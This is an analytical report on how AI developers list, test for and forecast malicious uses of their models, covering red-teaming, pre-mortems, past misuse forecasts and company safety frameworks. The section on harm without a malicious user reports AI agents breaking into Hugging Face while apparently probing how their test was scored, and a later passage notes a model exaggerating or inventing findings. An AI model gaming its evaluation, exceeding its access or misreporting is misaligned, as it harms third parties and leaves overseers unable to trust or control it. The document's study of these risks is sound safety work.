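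The researchers wrote that they had never before considered that someone could misuse their model to design toxic chemicals, although some of their earlier work had concerned dangerous diseases and toxins. While preparing a talk, they did a short exercise on a computer and concluded that this was possible. They did not make any of the chemicals. They published an account partly to alert others in their field, who might not have considered this either.

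People who emphasise the limits of imagination can point out that these specialists knew both the chemistry and the model, yet years of experience had not led them to think of the misuse. They had been trying to make medicines, and so had everyone they usually worked with.

But the case also supports people who put more trust in procedure. The misuse belonged to a well-known risk domain, and the researchers recognised it as soon as someone asked. A company that routinely wrote misuse cases for its products would have had to ask much earlier. The problem was that nobody had asked, which is much easier to fix than being unable to think of the answer.

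One case can't show which kind of omission is more common. Corrected omissions are also easier to study than those that persist. Without the institute's invitation, the paper might not exist and the gap might still be unknown.

### Why red-teaming favours known risks

Red-teamers could in principle find uses that are missing from the list. In September 2023, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held an online workshop to advise the UK government on how well this works, with participants from universities, charities, companies, the legal profession and government. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants thought red-teaming was useful for assessing known risks and medium-term risks, but had important limitations in identifying unknown or chronic risks.

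These conclusions are expert opinion, not experimental results, but there are good reasons to believe them. A red-teamer needs to know roughly what to try and how to recognise success. Chronic harms are hard to test for because they may appear only after many people have used a model for a long time. For example, one fake product review does little damage, but a steady supply could eventually make reviews worthless. A tester who spent an afternoon generating them would see only that the model writes plausible reviews.

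Goldstein and Sastry add that a company's own red-teamers may have limited time, lack expertise in some kinds of threat, and be prone to groupthink. Red-teamers who believe the company wants to release its product may also have an incentive to play down risks or avoid testing for new ones. More training in red-teaming would not remove that incentive.

It is also hard to know when to stop testing. If finding dangerous abilities depends mainly on how much work people put in, a company may test on a small scale, find nothing, and release a model that millions of users then explore much more thoroughly. Hicks and colleagues report that workshop participants preferred any government mandate for risk management to focus on a broader framework, with red-teaming as one part, rather than on a specific method.

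### Starting from a failure

One way to find more misuses is to hold a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and then explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article. People find it easier to raise doubts this way because the organiser has asked them to explain a failure, so they don't have to argue that one is likely.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to AI-assisted cyber, biological and chemical terrorism. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. The falsifiable predictions are valuable because most lists of possible misuses never state what would prove them wrong. If a major attack happens, researchers can check which predictions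 were correct and learn something about the pre-mortem method.

A pre-mortem can also direct attention to the developer's own decisions. Participants might ask why the company ignored an early warning or gave someone access, rather than follow the attacker through each stage as they might in a threat model of a cyberattack. But the Belfer Center's exercise starts with forms of terrorism that governments and developers already worry about, so it is more likely to reveal a new route to a known harm than a harm nobody has considered.

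A developer could give its team a less specific starting point, such as "A year after release, we have had to withdraw the model because of a misuse that was not on our list. What was it?" Each person could answer alone before the group discussion. This would take very little time, though participants would still be limited to what they could imagine.

### Bringing in people with different ideas

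That limit is easier to overcome if the people who answer are not all alike. Goldstein and Sastry argue that external testers have a wider range of expertise and may be less influenced by a company's biases. External testers can also warn the public if a company releases a model too early. The Swiss institute had a similar advantage over the drug researchers, because thinking about weapons was part of its job.

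External testers may lose some of this independence once they work for the company. A developer will often require them to sign a nondisclosure agreement to protect its intellectual property, which could discourage them from discussing what they find. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that a third party, such as an industry body or a government institute, could oversee the testing and vet each tester once, so that each company doesn't have to repeat the process. They also cite researchers who want legal protection for people who test models in good faith, so that companies don't close the testers' accounts.

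Bounties can reach people whom nobody would have thought to invite. Goldstein and Sastry propose rewarding people who discover the most harmful risks. But if a company pays only for outputs that break its existing rules, participants have little reason to look for uses that the rules don't mention. The company could offer a separate reward for a credible misuse that isn't on its list, even if the participant hasn't yet made the model do it. It would then need people to sort through many weak submissions without dismissing ideas just because they are unfamiliar.

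### Scenarios written by language models

Developers can also ask language models for ideas. Fatigue was apparently one of the students' problems with STRIDE, but it doesn't limit a model, which can combine thousands of actors, targets and methods. Goldstein and Sastry point to early research in which AI systems found social groups that another model described offensively. They see promise in such methods partly because judging an output is often easier than producing it. People could therefore have a model write many scenarios and spend their own time choosing among them.

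There is little direct evidence about how good these scenarios would be. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) tested a related skill by having five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rate cybersecurity risks that human experts also rated. On average, the models' ratings were 1.66 points lower than the experts'. In SaferAI's cyber study, simulated experts likewise predicted smaller increases in damage than human experts did.

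Both studies measured how models judge risks that somebody had already described, so they can't show whether models think of good scenarios. They do suggest caution about letting a model shorten its own list, because a model that tends to rate risks lower than experts do may discard scenarios the experts would have kept. The models in both studies are no longer the most capable, and newer ones might do better.

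Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by giving a language model the same task as the STRIDE students and counting the real, incorrect and missed threats. They would need a new system to analyze and an unpublished answer key, because a model might have learned the existing catalogue during training. To test for original ideas, they would also need experts to credit real threats that were not in the key.

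Language models could share blind spots with people, since they learn from much of the same published material, and they could share even more with one another. If two models produced almost identical lists, the capture–recapture formula would give a low estimate of the number of missing misuses, even if both lists left out many of the same misuses. Lists from models are probably most useful as additions to lists that people write independently.

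### Exploring what a model can do

Testers can also explore the model without following the list. This is most useful when the list omits a misuse because nobody knew the model had the ability it requires. OpenAI's red-teamers heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice, so they did not have to predict that it would. Once testers discover an ability like this, they can ask who might want to misuse it.

Working out how someone could misuse an ability still takes imagination. A tester who hears a convincing synthetic voice may think of fraud but not of interfering with air traffic control. Exploring a model can therefore reveal an unexpected ability without revealing its most harmful use. The drug researchers also could have asked how someone might misuse their model without first learning anything new about it.

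Developers are more likely to connect an unexpected ability to its malicious uses if they show it to people from several fields. A pilot, a banker and a social worker would probably suggest different uses for the same voice. Reacting to one concrete ability also takes each specialist less time than writing a complete list of threats.

### Harm without a malicious user

Even a complete list of ways people could misuse a model would leave out harm that AI agents start themselves. In July 2026, agents whose hacking abilities OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring worked.

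No person had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a threat model that begins with a malicious user could have missed the incident even if it listed every criminal who might want to break into the company. Kaplan and Garrick's extra category would not necessarily have included it either, because a category for "other misuses" covers only misuse.

The EU Code and California's SB 53 treat loss of control as a separate risk, and developers can do the same. Developers need to ask what an agent might do while carrying out an ordinary task, which systems it could reach, and what would stop it. The Hugging Face incident began with a routine evaluation inside the company that built the model.

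## How well earlier lists predicted later misuse

Even a long list of misuses is of little use if they never happen. Some people trust forecasts enough to base developers' tests on them. They point to warnings that came years before the first recorded case, and to the risk of waiting when a developer can't recall a published model. Others think forecasts of misuse have been so unreliable that developers learn more by releasing a model gradually and watching what people do with it.

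Past forecasts give some evidence about who is right. Goldstein and Sastry describe observed misuse by its application, actor and frequency. A forecast can be wrong about any of these, or only about the date. Getting only the date wrong does the least damage to a test list, because the test becomes useful later. If the forecast gets the application wrong, testers measure the wrong ability.

### Public encryption in the 1980s

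In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that the Soviets would break into American networks if encryption source code became public. According to Goldstein and Sastry, the Soviets did not. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide crimes such as sharing child sexual abuse material.

The analysts correctly expected people to misuse public encryption, but they were wrong about who would misuse it and how. A test based on their fear would have measured how much the code helped an intruder, and revealed almost nothing about how well the code hid a criminal from the police.

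Goldstein and Sastry call such errors routine in security. They blame mirror-imaging and abilities that nobody knew a system had when it came out. But they chose this case because the forecast failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often forecasts fail. The Soviet Union also broke up in 1991, so what people originally feared had only a few years to happen.

### The 2018 report

The best-known early list of AI misuses came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published a year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described possible attacks on digital, physical and political security. They considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They stressed that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that people would invent malicious uses the paper did not include.

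Later accounts often left out these caveats. Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) presented the work as a forecast of rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade. The original horizon ended in 2023, but a reader of the article would wait until 2028 to grade the scenarios.

Some of the digital scenarios were accurate about both the application and the type of actor. Brundage and colleagues suggested that fraudsters might no longer need to speak their victims' language. Eight years later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that would sound more engaging and less obviously non-native. Brundage and colleagues also thought that chatbots might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. The $25 million video-call fraud in Marchal and colleagues'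 data came close to that by early 2024.

The physical scenarios are much harder to grade. In one, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot, which follows the ministry's own robots into the building and waits for the finance minister. Others involve swarms of armed drones and hijacked driverless cars. AI companies' threat reports and the 191 cases collected by Marchal and colleagues cover generative AI, so they would contain few such attacks even if many had happened. A grader would need police and military records.

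None of the 2018 scenarios involves someone using AI to help make a biological weapon, which is now near the top of most official lists. Either specialists overlooked a serious danger then or today's lists exaggerate it. The incident record can't show which is true, because nobody has yet recorded a successful attack of this kind.

### GPT-2 and machine-written news

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version. OpenAI said it could imagine people using the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. Many academics who studied language were unimpressed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported claims that the model was nothing special and that the company only wanted media attention.

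OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits. In August 2019, OpenAI warned that malicious use of the second-largest version could change its plan to release the largest, but it did not specify how much misuse that would take.

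When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had done it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Researchers at Cornell University, another partner, asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so the final release seemed to add little risk.

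OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Its researchers had sorted potential attackers into three tiers by skill and resources, and the most skilled were the most likely to go unnoticed. The finding is therefore better evidence about amateurs on public forums than about intelligence agencies.

People did eventually misuse a model to write long news articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese actor who used ChatGPT to write Spanish articles denigrating the United States, and got mainstream news outlets in Latin America to publish them. OpenAI had not seen a Chinese actor manage this before. This happened six years after GPT-2's release, with a far more capable model.

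The critics were therefore largely right about GPT-2, and OpenAI's forecast looks like a weak reason to have withheld it. But OpenAI was right about language models in general, so the misuse it predicted was a good choice for a list of things to test in each new model.

### GPT-3 and dubious medicines

OpenAI could see much more of what people did with GPT-3 because it hosted the model and controlled who could use it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares what the company expected with what it found after almost two years. Its first author, Miles Brundage, was also first author of the 2018 report.

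OpenAI designed its rules and detection systems mainly for the risks it anticipated, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a model that writes code. It later stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including sending spam to promote dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

OpenAI admits that it did not anticipate some of these uses, and that others were more common than it expected. The two errors need different remedies. Spam was on the company's own 2019 list, so at least in that case it identified the use but underestimated how common it would be. An early count of real cases would have helped with that error, but better brainstorming would not have.

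The mistaken forecast also affected the safeguards. People who ran earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers. In a pilot study, the limits made little difference to how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts, which amplify misleading content or draw people to it, might be the greater risk.

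This is probably the strongest evidence for watching what users do, because testing the model beforehand would not have revealed the mistake. But observation also had limits. Long articles had seemed less important in 2022 but mattered again in 2025, and the actor behind the Latin American articles also used ChatGPT to write short comments. OpenAI gave no figures for each kind of misuse and could count only the users it caught.

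### The UCL ranking, seven years later

The delegates at UCL's 2019 workshop looked 15 years ahead, so their ranking can't be fully judged until 2034. The table gives provisional grades for six of the crimes they ranked.

| Crime | Level of concern in 2019 | Evidence by 2026 | Grade so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High (ranked first) | The most common tactic in Marchal and colleagues' data, and central to many scams | Right |
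| Tailored phishing | High | Scammers use models to write messages for particular groups of victims | Right about the application |
| AI-written fake news | High | Propagandists use it, with little measured effect on elections | Scale too high so far |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Records of generative AI misuse would not show it | Too early |
| Learning-based cyberattacks | Medium | AI companies have documented large campaigns | Too low |
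| AI-assisted stalking | Low | Individual prosecutions, but no reliable count | Reasoning doubtful |

The prediction about the top-ranked crime was clearly right, though not very difficult to make. Brundage and colleagues had noted a year earlier that companies were already selling software that imitated voices, and fraudsters had always posed as other people. Tailored phishing also occurred, and an example from OpenAI shows how specific the targeting became. One network often pursued American men in their forties who worked in medicine, replying to their social media posts about golf.

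The delegates considered learning-based cyberattacks harmful and profitable, but were less sure that anyone could carry them out. That doubt was reasonable in 2019, but a ranking can become outdated when one of its criteria depends on the current state of the technology.

One earlier list ranked stalking low on the assumption that it could not grow in scale. In 2025, US prosecutors described a Massachusetts man who had set up chatbots to pose as a university professor he was stalking. The chatbots gave strangers her address and invited them to her home. There was still only one victim, but the software let one man involve many other people in harassing her. This case casts doubt on that assumption, though a single case can't show that stalking deserved a high rank.

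### Sexual deepfakes

Forecasters had an unusual advantage with sexual deepfakes because the misuse had already begun. People started putting others' faces into adult videos in late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were still writing their report. The report discussed the videos as an early sign that people might stop trusting what they see, and as an example of how websites can slow the spread of a technique, but it did not discuss the harm to the people whose faces appeared. The report's scope doesn't explain the omission, because its definition of malicious use included threats to the security of individuals.

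The UCL workshop did not rank sexual deepfakes as a separate crime either. The delegates' examples of impersonation were posing as someone's child, getting into secure systems and faking videos of public figures. Sexual images might have fitted under blackmail or the broad, low-ranked category of stalking. OpenAI had no reason to include sexual deepfakes in its list for GPT-2, because the model produced only text.

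By September 2023, millions of people were visiting websites that made such images. The specialists correctly foresaw convincing fake video, but they looked for the harm in politics and fraud when people were already using the technology to humiliate others. A developer that had listed what people were doing with face-swapping software in early 2018 would have predicted this misuse better than either expert group.

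### The 2024 elections

Warnings about AI and elections grew stronger as the technology improved. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues imagined fake videos of politicians and personalised disinformation aimed at swing districts. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a study OpenAI helped produce, warned in 2023 that propaganda could become highly scalable. The Decoder quotes its main judgement, that language models "will likely transform online influence operations".

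In January 2024, at the start of a year in which dozens of countries held elections, experts in the World Economic Forum's annual survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That same month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Forecasters had described this use of AI, but an American political consultant arranged the calls, which was less expected.

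Later studies found less disruption than many people had feared. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes that *WIRED* had collected. In half of them, nobody intended to deceive. For the rest, they argued that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections. They found no clear evidence that these changed the results.

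For 2024, forecasters were right about how AI would be misused but mostly overestimated the scale. However, both studies relied on cases that attracted attention, so they could have missed messages sent privately to a few voters. What changed someone's vote is also very hard to measure. The 2023 study predicted a transformation without giving a date, so one year of elections can't refute that prediction.

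### AI-run cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the clearest case of an early warning that came true. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They expected attackers to start using it to choose targets, avoid detection and find flaws in software, autonomously or alongside people. They based this partly on experiments by security researchers. In one, a fully automated system wrote tweets suited to each target's interests, and many people clicked on the links in them.

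| Date | Forecast or record |
|---|---|
| 2017 | In a survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents expect attackers to use AI within 12 months |
| February 2018 | Brundage and colleagues warn of increasingly automated hacking |
| February 2019 | UCL delegates rate learning-based cyberattacks as a medium concern |
| January 2025 | Google reports that government-backed hackers use Gemini to work faster, but not to develop new capabilities |
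| August 2025 | Anthropic describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports that a Chinese state-backed group used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign, which it had detected in September |

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the spying campaign and that people stepped in for a few important decisions. The estimate comes from the company that sells the model, and Anthropic also noted that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up. Even so, the two cases are much closer to the automated hacking in the 2018 scenarios than anything Google described in January.

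The forecasters were right about the application, and both criminals and states were involved. They were less accurate about the timing. If the conference-goers meant attacks like these, they expected them years too early, although simpler uses of AI could have gone unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues' five-year horizon ended in 2023, about two years before Anthropic's cases. They also expected attackers to use specialised techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Instead, the attackers in both cases used a general-purpose model that millions of people use for ordinary programming.

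Developers could have acted on the warning about hacking without knowing when the misuse would begin. An inexpensive test of hacking skills, repeated for each new model, would have shown reassuringly little skill for years and then an increase. A developer that waited for a documented hacking campaign would have started testing when attackers were already using the models, with no earlier results for comparison.

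OpenAI (2025), published between Anthropic's two reports, stated that the company had found no evidence that its models gave attackers novel offensive capabilities. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's findings, because the spies in Anthropic's case relied mostly on standard hacking tools. AI greatly increased the amount of work they could do but didn't give them new methods. That evidence would support a forecast of automation but not one of "novel capabilities".

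### Why forecasts are hard to grade

Whether a list predicted fake job applications also depends on how strictly its wording is read. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who used AI at each step of applying for jobs under false identities. OpenAI's 2019 list included impersonating others online, which is broad enough to cover this. But none of the scenarios from 2018 or the crimes ranked at UCL describes a fake job applicant, and a developer that had tested its model for phishing would not have known how convincingly it could invent a work history.

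A feared use may also be missing from the record because somebody prevented it. OpenAI was looking for political propaganda from the day it opened access to GPT-3, which may be partly why so much of the misuse it found was of other kinds. If a warning leads to a safeguard that works, the forecast will look like a false alarm. But people can defend a bad forecast with the same argument, so anyone who makes it needs to show that someone tried the misuse and the safeguard stopped it.

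Other misuse stays out of public view. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some had received step-by-step answers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and the law did not require it to. Anyone grading forecasts from public records before that report would have missed these requests.

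A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If investigators have a one-in-ten chance of discovering each case, and the cases are independent, the chance that they discover none of ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An empty record would therefore be quite likely even after ten real cases. Records can also include things that did not happen. ITPro's *OpenAI says hackers keep trying to use its services for cyber attacks* mentions that the activity OpenAI uncovered included a hoax about the use of AI.

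Some feared uses may not have happened yet. The GPT-2 list's prediction about news articles would have looked wrong in November 2019 but at least partly right in 2025. If a prediction has no deadline, a forecaster can keep claiming that the harm is still to come.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are the hardest to judge. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack with AI at 1%, and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of five years without an attack is then about 95% (0.99⁵) by the first estimate and about 99.5% by the second. These probabilities are so close that five years without an attack would be very little evidence of which expert is right, even though one estimate is ten times the other.

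### What a fair scoring rule would need

Forecasters would have to commit to specific predictions before the results are known. "AI will make fraud worse" is too vague to grade. A better forecast would be that, by the end of 2028, police in at least five countries will have charged someone with using a live cloned voice to get money from a victim's family. This specifies the application, the actor, the scale, the deadline and the evidence that would count.

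They should also give probabilities. The Brier score, a common way to grade them, is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives one misuse an 80% chance and it happens, and gives another a 60% chance and it doesn't. The average score is

((0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)²) ÷ 2 = (0.04 + 0.36) ÷ 2 = 0.20

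Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, so this forecaster did only slightly better than a person with no opinion.

Expert foresight is useful to the extent that it beats a simple rule, such as "criminals will do what they did last year, with better tools", so comparing the forecasts with such a rule is even more informative. That rule would have predicted impersonation scams, phishing and spam. In 2018 it would also have predicted more sexual deepfakes. It would probably have missed hacking campaigns run largely by a model, so the 2018 forecasters deserve the most credit for predicting those.

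The score also has to count omissions, or forecasters could do well by listing only the misuses they are sure of. A grader could check what share of the serious misuses recorded by the deadline were on the list. That would penalise the expert groups for omitting sexual deepfakes, and OpenAI for omitting the GPT-3 misuses it did not anticipate. Entries would need to be about equally broad, because an entry as broad as "crime" would cover almost any misuse.

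To account for misuse that was prevented, forecasters could make conditional predictions, such as how many people will attempt a misuse if a developer releases a model with certain safeguards. Graders would then count both blocked and successful attempts. Developers hold most of this information, so they would have to share it with someone independent. For models with downloadable weights, nobody has a complete log of attempts, so graders would have to rely on surveys and investigations.

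Developers put a use on a test list because testing it seems worth the effort, and they may not expect the misuse to happen. A 2% chance of a terrible attack can justify a test, though such an attack usually won't happen. Even a good scoring rule for forecasts would therefore not be quite the right way to judge the list. The list would deserve criticism if the developers had treated the attack as likely, or if a test that took less work would have given the same information.

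Graders can score a forecast of a catastrophe by checking predictions about the steps that should come before it. Someone who fears that models will help novices make biological weapons could predict how many volunteers will complete a harmless laboratory procedure with next year's model, or how often banned users will have asked for help with a particular stage of making a weapon. Graders could test these predictions within a year. The results would show whether the forecaster understands what limits attackers today, but a forecaster could predict every step correctly and still misjudge how many people would want to carry out the attack.

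## Whether to test a few catastrophic uses or many common ones

It may take decades to find out whether a forecast about a rare attack was right, but a developer has to choose its tests before each release. Its list may contain hundreds of malicious uses, and a team that runs six uplift trials a year can study only a few of them closely.

Some people would spend most of the testing budget on the few uses that could kill thousands of people. Others would spread it across harms that are already common, such as fraud, sexual deepfakes and harassment.

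### Why a developer might keep the list short

Testing one use properly takes much more than asking the model a set of questions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, asks testers to approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of a model. Testers use the strongest settings and the best supporting software on a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, they may also retrain the model as an attacker would. Automated tests come first, and "deep dives" such as laboratory studies can follow.

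For each use on the list, the company must also maintain a threat model, define two levels of dangerous capability (High and Critical), and prepare safeguards. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. Few companies could do all this for a hundred uses. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "go deep" in the categories it tracked and keep a broader view of other risks through monitoring.

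People who favour a short list also point out that some mistakes can't be corrected. A company that misses a common fraud can suspend the accounts, add a safeguard and test for the fraud next time, and some victims may recover their money, but the company can't undo a pandemic. OpenAI similarly argues that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks, but that a harm that has never happened may require significant safeguards before there is any experience of it to learn from.

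### OpenAI's five criteria

If the risk from a capability meets five criteria, OpenAI makes that capability a "tracked category" and measures it for every major release. The last column shows whether one common crime meets them.

| Criterion | Meaning | Cloning a relative's voice to obtain money |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | A clear path to many thefts, but not to harm on the scale OpenAI means |
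| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Yes, because listeners can judge the clones |
| Severe | Thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars | No, unless losses grew enormously |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, the same actor could not do it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Possibly, for an unskilled fraudster making many calls |
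| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Yes, because the family loses the money at once |

Common crimes are off the list mainly because of how severe harm is defined. A fraud that cost $50 million would have to happen 4,000 times to cause even $200 billion in losses.

Three categories meet the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Only the first two mainly concern misuse.

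The measurability criterion can exclude even the gravest harms from OpenAI's list of tracked categories, so the list doesn't reflect severity alone. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier of "research categories", partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The company still builds safeguards to keep its models from helping with such weapons.

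OpenAI also dropped persuasion, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. The company continued to ban political manipulation in its products and to investigate influence campaigns. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revision as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others raising concerns.

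OpenAI was still using the framework's levels in late 2026. In August, the company had announced that it was rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In November, it gave the same rating to a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

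### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other harms to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects. It has no checklist like OpenAI's. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and in November METR's *Published company policies* still listed it as the latest version.

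Two of the policy's thresholds concern misuse. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Other thresholds cover automated research and sabotage by AI systems.

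Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, even for this short list. A short list leaves more time for each test, but good tests are still hard to design.

Google DeepMind and Meta both start by identifying possible harms, according to the policies quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve developers' policies. Google DeepMind's staff analyse the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then set each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. Meta's staff judge how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of their catastrophic scenarios. This criterion is much like OpenAI's "net new" criterion, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria.

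These methods leave a lot to judgement. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that METR compared includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own. The companies disagreed even though both were looking for severe harms, had similar products and could read the same research.

### How far developers agree

METR lists the threats that each of the twelve policies covered in December 2025. The table counts how many name each threat.

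| Threat | Policies that name it |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks, including malware | 11 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 |
| Fraud, harassment, or sexual images of adults | 0 |

Ten of the twelve name both weapons and cyberattacks. Of the other two, the Korean company Naver gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse but doesn't mention cyberattacks, and Cohere names malware but no weapons. METR's list is a summary, and some entries give only examples, so the absence of fraud from an entry doesn't prove that the policy ignores it. But the omissions do show that fraud is rarely prominent enough to appear in a summary. The pattern seems to have lasted, because Zhang found in April 2026 that nearly all the published policies set triggers for CBRN and cyber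 capabilities.

The twelve companies may agree because they each examined the dangers and reached the same answer, but they also borrow from one another. OpenAI uses Meta's criteria and notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. If an early policy left out a common misuse for a poor reason, later policies could easily have repeated the omission.

Cohere and Nvidia are the main exceptions. METR observes that both emphasise risks in particular domains rather than concentrating only on catastrophe. Cohere's list includes child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. Nvidia's includes manipulation and large-scale discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks. These policies show that a developer can include everyday harms in its main safety document, but they don't show that it tests for those harms well.

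OpenAI has written two lists of risks with very different thresholds for harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. That financial threshold is at least 200 times lower than the one in the other list, the company's own framework. Yet manipulation is the only category added in the 2026 list that mainly concerns misuse. The list also adds loss of control, but it still leaves out fraud.

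OpenAI has set three levels of danger for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none yet for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release deals with many manipulation risks better than evaluation beforehand. This makes sense for an influence campaign on a hosted service, because a political post may look ordinary until a hundred accounts post the same message. Monitoring does not help with models that people can download, and OpenAI has released some of those too.

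### The case for testing common harms

Supporters of a broader list point to misuse that already hurts people. Fraudsters clone voices, and people make sexual images of classmates and colleagues, so nobody has to estimate whether these uses will occur. A test that leads a developer to block one of them could prevent harm within weeks of release.

Common uses are also easier to learn from. If testers conclude that listeners can detect a model's cloned voices, and fraudsters then use the model to fool hundreds of families, the developer learns that the test was wrong and can improve it. Testers who study pandemic weapons will hopefully never get such a correction, so they could rely on a poor test for years without finding out.

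The people most at risk rarely decide which uses get tested. OpenAI says it may use feedback from academic researchers, independent specialists, industry bodies, and the US government and its partners when it chooses categories. It doesn't name victims' advocates, consumer organisations or schools, although some of the specialists might come from them. A similar list in its later document adds the European Commission.

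CDT and Data & Society objected to NIST's draft on the grounds that developers may care less about harms a list leaves out. The criteria for choosing tests can have the same effect, even if nobody intends it. For example, ranking harms by deaths and dollars will put the theft of a company database above a fake sexual image of a student that her classmates pass around, because the company's loss is much easier to price.

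Developers can reply that their catastrophic-risk policies are only part of their work. OpenAI says its safety measures address many harms below its threshold for severe harm, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

Catastrophic and common harms don't get the same public commitments. For tracked categories, OpenAI's framework includes a promise to publish the scope of testing for major releases and the reasons for releasing a model. It includes no such promise for fraud or harassment, so outsiders have less to check. They also have little idea how much common harm a company would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and found that many thresholds used words such as "severe" without any way to measure them.

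### Comparing a model with what people already have

Both sides can appeal to marginal risk, since testing has little value if a model adds nothing to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They designed it for models with downloadable weights, but a developer could use its six steps for any release:

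1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm people already do without the model.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as spam filters or checks on bank transfers.
4. Gather evidence of what the model adds, given that existing risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
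6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

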